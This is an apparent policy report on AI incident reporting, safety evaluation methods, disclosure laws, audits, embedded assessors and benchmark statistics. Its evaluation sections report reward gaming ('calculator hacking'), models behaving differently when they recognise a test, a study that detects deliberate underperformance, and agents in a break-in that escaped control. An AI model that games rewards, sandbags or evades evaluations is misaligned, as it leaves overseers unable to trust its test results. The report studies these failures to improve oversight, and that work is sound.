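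Discarding the ricin case seems too strict. Investigators may need weeks to find out whether a chatbot helped someone make a poison, and other countries could use that time to check for similar requests. It would be better to issue a confidential alert for any suspected weapons case and keep it open until investigators rule out a role for AI. An alert takes much less work than full coordination, so a false one does less damage.

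The study came out before the break-in at Hugging Face, but its rule on loss of control would probably have covered it. The first country to learn of the break-in would have had to tell the others without waiting to add up the damage.

### Harms that never become a single event

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of a possible mental health crisis. Many of them would presumably have been unwell even without ChatGPT. An agency can't treat this as a new emergency every week, but it shouldn't ignore it just because there is no single incident to report.

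Gomez and colleagues recommend borrowing a method from finance, where firms track fraud losses and issue an alert when the losses exceed an agreed limit. AI companies would regularly measure a harm in the same way and report any unusual rise. For example, an agency might require a report if the share of users in crisis stayed a fifth above its usual level for a month. At ChatGPT's scale, a rise of that size would mean about 100,000 more people in crisis each week.

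Companies would first have to agree on what to measure. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with its Claude models for signs that the models might undermine users' judgement or control over their lives. It found severe potential for this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but the share grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Nobody can compare this with OpenAI's figure, because the two companies measured different things. If each company chose its own normal level, one with a harmful product could treat a high level of harm as normal and never have to report it. An agency should therefore also set an upper limit, so that a company has to explain any harm above it, even if the level is stable.

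## What a safety evaluation shows and what must be disclosed about it

A safety evaluation can warn an agency earlier than most incident reports, but a score such as "44%" is of little use if the agency doesn't know what kind of test produced it.

### Capability, tendency and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when the tester tries to get the best out of it. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, asks a model to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 scored 44% and its predecessor o1 scored 35%, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) report in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*

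A tendency test measures what a model does in ordinary work, without anyone asking for the behaviour. OpenAI has tested for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the reward in training that first appeared in its GPT-5.1 model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers took real ChatGPT conversations without identifying details, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often the behaviour appeared. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations.

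A safeguard test measures whether protections work when someone tries to get a model to do something forbidden. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test gives a new model real requests that made earlier models misbehave, for example by writing sexual content that the company prohibits. The test covers only the model's own refusals. A fuller test would also include the filters around the model and an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal.

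A low capability score is reassuring only if the tester tried hard to draw out the model's abilities. The model may lack the skill, but the tester may also have given it poor instructions or too little time, or its safeguards may have blocked the task. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that published reports often don't show which explanation is correct. They also warn that a model can look less dangerous than it is if the company reports only tests with the safeguards switched on. Anyone who later gets past the safeguards will have access to the model's full abilities.

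A low rate in a tendency test means that the model rarely misbehaved in the situations the tester chose. The model may still be capable of the misbehaviour, and it may act differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

The reader of a safeguard test first has to check what the score counts. If it counts successful attacks, a low score means that these attackers failed with these methods, and a more patient attacker may succeed. If it counts refusals, a low score proves that the safeguard is weak, because the transcript contains the forbidden answers. An agency can ask for a fix based on that result alone, but after a low capability score it should first ask how the testers ran the test.

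### Whether a test measures what it claims to

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Predictive validity is the degree to which its results forecast what happens in real use. A test can have construct validity without predictive validity. For example, ExploitGym may well be a good measure of hacking skill, but no score on it would have predicted the July break-in.

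*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined whether language model benchmarks measure what they are meant to measure, which is known as construct validity. From 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, the review selected 445 that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A team of 29 experts then answered the same questions about each paper.

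Almost all the papers had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Contested definitions were common in tests of alignment, where words such as "harmlessness" have no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27% took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easiest to get. Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure.

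One benchmark, for example, reuses questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't predict how well a model calculates with large numbers. A safety test can have a similar flaw, for instance if its harmful requests are so blunt that any model would refuse them.

The review is a better guide to common faults than to the quality of today's safety tests. Only about 8% of the benchmarks it covers concern alignment, and none is newer than 2024. The reviews also relied on the experts' judgement, and when two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

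One way to check construct validity is to compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should be distinguishable from scores on tests of other abilities. If scores on a "harmlessness" test tracked models' general ability more closely than their scores on other harmlessness tests, the test would probably be measuring general ability instead of harmlessness.

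The software around a model can also change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared models used directly with the same models inside a program that splits a task and combines the partial answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the share of safe answers was 1 to 38 percentage points lower with the program, depending on the model. Splitting the questions may have garbled some of them, so part of the drop may be unrelated to safety. Either way, a deployer that uses such a program cannot rely on the developer's score.

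### Whether tests predict behaviour after release

Little evidence on this has been published. Only 31% of the papers in Bean and colleagues' sample compared their results with a more realistic setting. The most direct study of safety is by Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and studied the company's own chat product.

The researchers forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed the forecasts before they looked at the figures from real use. They also went back over three earlier releases. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, and used another OpenAI model to classify which replies counted as misbehaviour.

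When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulated conversations correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that Challenging Prompts also covers, the simulated conversations were right 92% of the time and Challenging Prompts 54%, hardly better than chance. Hard prompts are still useful for testing how a model behaves under pressure, but they are a poor way to predict whether the public will see a problem more or less often.

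The simulation did less well against a much simpler baseline, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average, largely because many of the rates had barely changed. An agency that only wants to predict next month's rate for a mature product may be able to use last month's rate.

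The largest error was for calculator hacking, which was forecast at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations but occurred at a rate of 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the test environment and the real one, and they accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now.

The main study leaves out business customers, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file. The researchers also tried simulating the tools that agents use inside OpenAI, with promising results, but these fall far short of showing that a test can predict something like the July break-in. Outsiders could at least repeat the chat study. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were weaker but still informative, so a testing institute could start without a company's private logs.

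### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester runs a model 1,000 times and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1,000. That chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%.

When a model completes 1,000 independent test runs without failing, evaluators can rule out failure rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but they can't rule out lower rates. At any rate above 0.3%, more than 95% of such tests would have had at least one failure. If people run the model 10 million times a day, it could still fail 30,000 times a day.

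A quick way to get the same limit is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs. To show that a failure happens no more than once in a million runs (ten times a day in this example), the tester would need about three million clean runs.

Calculator hacking was rare enough that a test of ordinary size could miss it. At the rate it actually occurred, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain no cases about 70% of the time, while a sample of ten million would contain about 3,500.

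The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester used 50 prompts and ran each one 20 times, the 1,000 runs might provide little more information than 50 independent runs, and the limit would then be close to 6%. The calculation also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the limit doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the test runs resemble real use. Even a million runs without a failure are no evidence of how a model will behave with a payment system that the testers never connected. Attackers deliberately make real use differ from the tests by searching for a wording that causes a failure and then reusing it. Testers should also look for hard cases, but the failure rate they find will then no longer apply to ordinary users.

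Developers should print the upper limit on the failure rate next to any claim of "no failures observed", along with a sentence on how the test differed from real use.

### What a reader needs in order to interpret a result

| Information | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | The company may have tested an earlier version than the one it released |
| Elicitation | Weak prompting can make a capable model look incapable |
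| Tools | A model that can search the web or run code may do far better than one that can't |
| Budget | More attempts or more computing time can raise the score |
| Sample size | No failures in 50 runs and no failures in 50,000 look the same |
| Scoring | Multiple choice may be too easy, and an automated grader can make mistakes |
| Human baseline | Nobody can tell whether 44% is the level of a student or of an expert |
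| Threshold for concern | The company can decide after the test that the result was acceptable |

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues drew up with advice from 23 experts, covers most of this list for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, include reporting which safeguards were active during the test and what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. If some details could help a person build a weapon, the company can show them to an independent body, such as a government testing institute, and publish that body's statement instead. STREAM rates only the reporting, so a poor test that is thoroughly described would score well.

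Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to three reports from spring 2025. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For their best-reported tests, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19. None of the three included an example question, a full account of the elicitation, or a statement of what would have disproved its conclusions.

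The omissions could mislead readers. OpenAI had used an easier version of the virology test, in which the model picks a single right answer. On that version o3 and o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that o3, the newer model, was no better at virology. The nine-point gap appeared only when SecureBio made the models identify every correct answer, a method it published after OpenAI's report. Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with older Gemini models. The results looked much more alarming when Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, because Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three.

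All three models are now several generations old, and Reed and colleagues deliberately picked companies that already disclosed a lot. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the reports developers publish today.

Later proposals address other gaps. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) offers a common format for combining results from different published sources. The format can't fill in unpublished information, and it doesn't show whether a score is good enough for a particular use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* proposes a scorecard that lists a separate safety rate for each benchmark under each kind of surrounding software. This would help deployers most, because they could look up the results for the setup closest to their own product. The big laboratories and testing institutes had not adopted the proposal when it appeared in March 2026.

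### What the laws require

California's SB 53 requires far less detail than STREAM. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk and what thresholds they use. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't prescribe any test, sample size or pass mark, and it doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators.

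It does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. The developer must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the published one.

New York's RAISE Act will require large frontier developers to publish a framework and similar summaries from January 2027.

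The EU asks developers to disclose more, but mostly to the AI Office rather than the public. The AI Act requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk using standardised, up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make the models misbehave. Developers must document the methods and results, and the office can demand the documents. Signatories of the Code of Practice also send the office a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The Code also calls for independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the signatory has searched and found nobody qualified. Signatories must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

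A developer could meet California's requirements with a few paragraphs that leave out half the items in the table above. The state could fix much of this by copying the EU's rule on random samples. Attaching five transcripts takes minutes, and an expert can often tell from them whether a test was realistic. Developers could send sensitive samples only to the Office of Emergency Services.

The state would still rely on the developer's account. SB 53 leaves it to companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and to government bodies to verify that evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* concludes that for this to work, California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

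### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out what serious verification would involve. Auditors would check a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with relevant standards, using secure access to information that the public can't see. The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader can place in the findings:

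| Level | Duration | What the auditors can examine | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system from the outside, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, records of past incidents, and staff in several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
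| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model in full, and any area that worries them | Not yet possible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All systems, computing hardware and decision-making, closely enough to detect active deception | Not yet possible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception.

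They also warn that an audit can be right about the product it examined but wrong about the company. The July break-in, six months after they wrote, is a good example. Most of the agents ran on the unreleased research model, so even a flawless audit of ChatGPT would have missed the danger. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the same case to argue that tests of the finished model come too late. Apollo does this kind of work and benefits from demand for it, but the timeline of the break-in supports the argument.

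Audit findings also go out of date. A developer can connect a model to a new tool the day after the audit ends. Brundage and colleagues propose that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### The embedded assessors of autumn 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR staff "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in the company's offices using its equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also working with Anthropic as evaluators.

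METR has been willing to disagree with Anthropic, its host. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One problem was that a survey on the use of the model was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its size and wording. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

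Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, state that the company had made redactions and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

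An earlier METR project had much less trouble of this kind. METR stated that its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, was missing no important information except where noted. Comparing two projects on different subjects proves little, but it would be natural for a company to redact more when evaluators see more.

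OpenAI's scheme is narrower. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access. On 16 November the company named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them, from training to internal use.

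The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms unusually clearly:

- Transluce can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their unedited reasoning.
- It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides.
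- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and covers computing costs, but doesn't pay Transluce.
- OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce may say publicly if they affected its conclusions.
- Transluce may not publish any results about internal models.

Transluce itself writes that this is not comparable to employee-level access. The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging term, since outsiders know least about those models.

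Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees matters because they can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reasonably argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the assessors are credible, the investigations are valuable and OpenAI acted voluntarily, but that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise.

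The Super Intelligence Force's deadline for SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire an external auditor is 31 December 2026, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The commitment is voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, so some auditors may start work before they have those standards to audit against. A company could meet the December deadline by contracting for the lightest kind of audit, because it is easier to verify that an auditor has been hired than how thorough the audit is.

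### Independence, access and redaction

An evaluator who uses only the public product can be independent and still miss what happens inside the company. Internal access solves that problem but makes the evaluator depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they examine or depend on it for money. Brundage and colleagues would add public disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. These rules are worth having, but they don't stop a company from ending an arrangement it dislikes.

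Developers can also refuse to let government testers evaluate a model before release. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). The institute had worked with Anthropic before, and the decision caused concern inside the British government.

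Redaction is easier to handle than lost access, because the public can have a shorter report as long as someone outside the company reads the full one. The same is true of incident investigations. Transluce's unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company but is not a public authority.

A law could require that the complete report also go to an agency such as New York's DIGIT or the EU AI Office, under the same secrecy as an incident report. If evaluators' access stayed voluntary, companies would probably respond to this requirement by showing them less. The law would therefore have to guarantee evaluators a minimum level of access. Brundage and colleagues' second level, which includes logs, past incidents and staff interviews, is a reasonable place to start.

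## How standard tests compare one system with another

Two systems' safety scores are comparable only if any difference between them comes from the systems rather than the testing methods. Developers choose most of the tests whose results they publish, and they run them in their own way. An agency that wants to know which of two systems is safer therefore usually needs someone to retest both in the same way.

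### What has to stay the same

To compare two systems, testers have to give them the same tasks, because any model looks safer when the harmful requests are blunt. They also have to use the same elicitation, which means everything they do to bring out a model's abilities, such as how they word the instructions and how much reasoning they allow.

A difference in tools can make a comparison misleading. When NIST analysed transcripts of its tests on CyBench, a hacking benchmark, it found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a task by finding the answer online, one such case for o3, and none for the other models. A score that includes these answers partly measures skill at searching the web.

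The resources given to the attacker also matter, especially the number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical misuse as 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 13% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% for Gemini 4 Neon. A tester who allowed ten attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra but only one on Gemini 4 Neon would wrongly rank GPT-6.2 Astra as less secure.

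Scores are also comparable only if the tests use the same graders and the same rule for a pass. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, uses two AI models to grade answers on a five-point scale. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as safe only if both graders gave it full marks. A more lenient rule would raise the scores, so comparing one model's strict score with another's lenient score shows little about which model is safer.

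Testers must also decide whether to test the model alone or the whole product, including its filters. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that deliberately mixes the two. The company tests closed models through their developers' services, and runs models with public weights on local machines without safety filters. This fairly compares what a criminal would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filters off. But the comparison cannot show which developer better trained its model to refuse, because a filter may have stopped the closed model's worst answers.

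A model's test results can even depend on which company hosts it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government testing institutes, warns in *Best Practice* (2026) that providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. One reason is that some providers compress the model to save computing power.

### Equal conditions or best effort

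A tester can give every model the same prompts and settings, or adjust them for each model until it performs as well as it can. Using the same prompts and settings shows how systems compare for users who would treat them alike, such as a hospital choosing between two chatbots for the same job. Adjusting them for each model shows what a determined person could get each system to do.

Suppose model A completes 30% of a set of hacking tasks and model B completes 20%, both with the same instructions. After testers spend a week tuning the instructions for each model, A completes 40% and B completes 60%. The untuned scores are suitable for a company that would use either model without tuning. An agency worried about criminals should look at the tuned scores, because a criminal can also spend a week tuning the instructions.

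The network advises evaluators to score answers the same way in every comparison, but to choose how far they standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. This is sensible, but evaluators who tune prompts and settings to get the best performance from each model should give each one the same number of staff hours and the same computing budget. If one model gets a week of tuning and its rival gets an hour, the result mostly reflects the difference in the testers' effort.

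Tuning also leaves fewer tasks for the final score, because testers who tune a model on the tasks they later report will tend to overstate its ability. As a starting point, the network suggests tuning on 70% to 80% of the tasks and reporting only on the rest. If a benchmark has 200 tasks and the testers set aside a quarter for the final score, they have 50. If a model completes half of those, its score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from most rivals.

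### AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, an industry consortium that also runs speed tests for AI hardware. *AILuminate* (2025) describes the method, which has four main steps:

1. A written standard defines the hazards and the types of user to simulate, and explains which answers count as violations.
2. Testers send the system a large set of prompts that its developer has not seen, and record the answers.
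3. Several AI models trained for the purpose judge each answer, and people rate a small percentage to check their accuracy.
4. MLCommons turns the share of violations into a grade for each hazard and an overall grade.

The benchmark covers twelve categories of hazard in three groups. Physical hazards include violent crime, self-harm and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Non-physical hazards include hate, defamation and breaches of privacy. Contextual hazards, such as unqualified medical advice from a chatbot, depend on the setting.

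MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that most grades compare a system with a reference made from accessible models:

| Grade | Share of answers that violate the standard |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's share |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference's share |
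| Poor | More than 3 times the reference's share |

A relative grade is easy to understand, but it depends on the reference. If the reference gives unsafe answers to 5% of prompts, a system that gives them to 7% still counts as Good. MLCommons warns that a good grade doesn't mean a system is free of risk. The benchmark also doesn't penalise needless refusals, so a chatbot that refused every request would get the top grade.

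Version 1.0 began in English and tests only one prompt and one answer at a time, so it misses harms that build up over a long conversation and anything an agent does with tools. A French edition followed, in which MLCommons lists bare models separately from complete systems. Google's Gemma 2 9b and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 Mini, both small and now old, each received a rating of Good as bare models.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several frontier models received safety grades of Good or Very Good in ordinary use. When testers added jailbreaks, every model tested became less safe. An agency should therefore ask for both results, because the ordinary-use grade mostly concerns users who aren't trying to defeat the safeguards.

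### Official guidance and joint tests

The US government has written instructions for running tests, not a graded benchmark of this kind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It is voluntary. Comments closed in March, and NIST's list of updates showed no final version in early December.

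The draft focuses on what models can do, although NIST says many of the draft's practices also apply to other behaviour. Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective, because a model with a high average score may behave inconsistently. An agency that followed the draft would know how to run a fair comparison, but it would still have to choose the benchmark and decide how much risk was acceptable.

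The international network has run the same tests in several countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members, including the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya. The network held its first joint exercise in November 2024. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes a second exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The testers gave two models with public weights more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, and compared an AI grader's verdicts with those of people.

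The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on which model did best. According to UK AISI, earlier exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". *Safety Under Scaffolding* gives one example, the drop in safe answers caused by the software around the models.

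The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. It covers automated tests of what models can do, but not tests of safeguards, tendencies or agents, which an agency would most want to compare after the break-in at Hugging Face. The network plans to cover agents next. The British and American institutes have continued to test some models together, and UK AISI reports that they found the Chinese model Kimi K3 less skilled at hacking than leading American models.

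### How large a difference has to be

Suppose system A gives unsafe answers to 4% of 1,000 prompts and system B to 6%. B looks half as dangerous again, but part of the gap may be luck. If the prompts are independent and each system gets its own sample, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.97 percentage points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of 1.9 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 3.9 points. B is probably worse, though perhaps only slightly.

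Now suppose the testers wrote 100 scenarios and worded each in ten ways. A system that gives an unsafe answer to one wording will often do so with the other nine, so 1,000 prompts contain less information than they seem to. If the correlation between answers within a scenario is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7.

The margin grows by a factor of the square root of 3.7, to about 3.7 points. The interval now runs from about −1.7 to 5.7, so the test can't show which system is safer. It also doesn't show that they are equally safe, because B could be more than five points worse.

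Adding more wordings of each scenario would help very little, and adding new scenarios would help far more. With 100 wordings of each scenario, the testers would have 10,000 prompts, which would give about as much information as 326 independent ones. The original 1,000 prompts were already equivalent to 270.

Testers can also narrow the interval by pairing the results, if both systems answered the same prompts. Suppose 30 prompts defeated both systems, another 10 defeated only A and another 30 defeated only B. The 30 shared failures cancel out, and only the 40 prompts on which the systems differed add much uncertainty. The margin is then

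1.96 × √(10 + 30 − 20² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 1.2 percentage points.

Repeated wordings still widen a paired interval, because a scenario that defeats only B will tend to do so in several wordings. An easy way to allow for this is to average the difference between the systems within each scenario and treat the 100 averages as the data. The table assumes that these differences also have a correlation of 0.3 within a scenario:

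| How the testers treat the results | 95% interval for B minus A, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, independent prompts | 0.1 to 3.9 |
| Separate samples, ten wordings per scenario | −1.7 to 5.7 |
| Paired by prompt, independent prompts | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Paired by prompt, ten wordings per scenario | −0.4 to 4.4 |

Pairing helps most when the systems tend to fail on the same prompts. It makes almost no difference if their failures are unrelated.

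Chance also affects test results because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The network recommends running each item several times and reporting the uncertainty. NIST's guidance, NIST AI 800-3, shows how a statistical model can separate the sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is. NIST demonstrated this approach on 22 frontier AI models and three benchmarks.

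AILuminate's broad grades avoid some false precision. With a reference rate of 5%, systems A and B would both receive a Good. But systems with rates of 2.4% and 2.6% would receive different grades, so the false precision remains near the boundaries between grades. An agency should see the percentages and their intervals along with the grade.

### Safety scores and general capability

A statistically solid lead on a safety test may still have little to do with safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how closely safety scores follow general ability across dozens of models. They combined each model's results on knowledge and reasoning tests into one capability score, then measured how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with it.

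Scores on many safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability and with the computing power used in training. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and for ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A developer could therefore raise its scores on these tests by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress in safety.

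A test with a high correlation can still be useful. If a model gives fewer dangerous medical answers because it knows more medicine, patients are better off. But the same increase in knowledge may help someone build a weapon, so the agency can't assume the model has become safer overall.

One remedy is to compare models of similar capability. If such models usually score 80 on a safety test and one scores 86, the extra six points are better evidence than the full score that its developer's safety work succeeded. The agency still needs the full score to decide about release, because the public is affected by how safe the model is overall, whatever the reason.

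Later work suggests that safety benchmarks fall into several groups. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models. One underlying factor explained 47% of the differences between models, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and the handling of harm that depends on context.

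Truthfulness was almost unrelated to strictness. Given this and the result from *Safetywashing*, an average of TruthfulQA and a refusal test probably mixes general ability with willingness to refuse. If the average rose, an agency couldn't tell from it which of the two had changed.

### The case for a mandatory common benchmark

A law could require an approved tester to run the same benchmark on every new frontier model and publish the results. The main argument for this is that developers otherwise choose tests that are hard to compare, or run none. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a review that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. By March 2024, evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of them.

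Voluntary testing also lets companies opt out. AILuminate's French edition omits models from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA because the companies either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to leave out the results. In the United States, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but didn't disclose the document or its metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), so outsiders can't use it to compare systems.

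Developers would train their systems to do well on the test, because once a score affects sales or legal approval, companies have a reason to improve the score without improving the product. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a NIST draft also warns about optimising a system for a particular benchmark.

Test makers usually keep their prompts hidden so that developers can't train systems on them. AILuminate uses hidden prompts, and Gray Swan keeps the items in its 17 benchmarks private. In July 2026, NIST began an evaluation programme that uses test data developers haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, as Bennet (2026) reports in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, so the programme's method is more useful as a model than its subject matter.

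The prompts are hard to keep secret, however, because testers usually send them to the developer's servers. A law would need to forbid developers from keeping the prompts or training on them, and the tester should replace some of the prompts in every round. A large bank of prompts would last longer if each test used only a few. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten prompts, chosen one at a time according to the model's earlier answers, were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks. This cut the cost by 97% to 99%. A test this short is good for ranking models but not for finding rare failures.

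A model might also behave better because it recognises the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for suspicious patterns, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. Their method caught at least 80% of cases in which they had told a model to be unusually cautious on only some prompts, but it also flagged 10% of normal models. They had created the deception with simple instructions, so the method might miss a model that hid its behaviour more skilfully.

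There is strong evidence for the objection that one score would hide different risks. HELM Safety averages five sets of tests, four of which concern harmful requests. Stewart and colleagues found that models passed 92% to 94% of the items in three of those four, which leaves little room to tell good models apart. The pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%, but it combines different behaviours. A quarter of its items ask for copyrighted text, while others ask for help with cybercrime or chemical weapons. Stewart and colleagues also found that a statistical model with three separate tendencies predicted AI models' answers better than any with just one.

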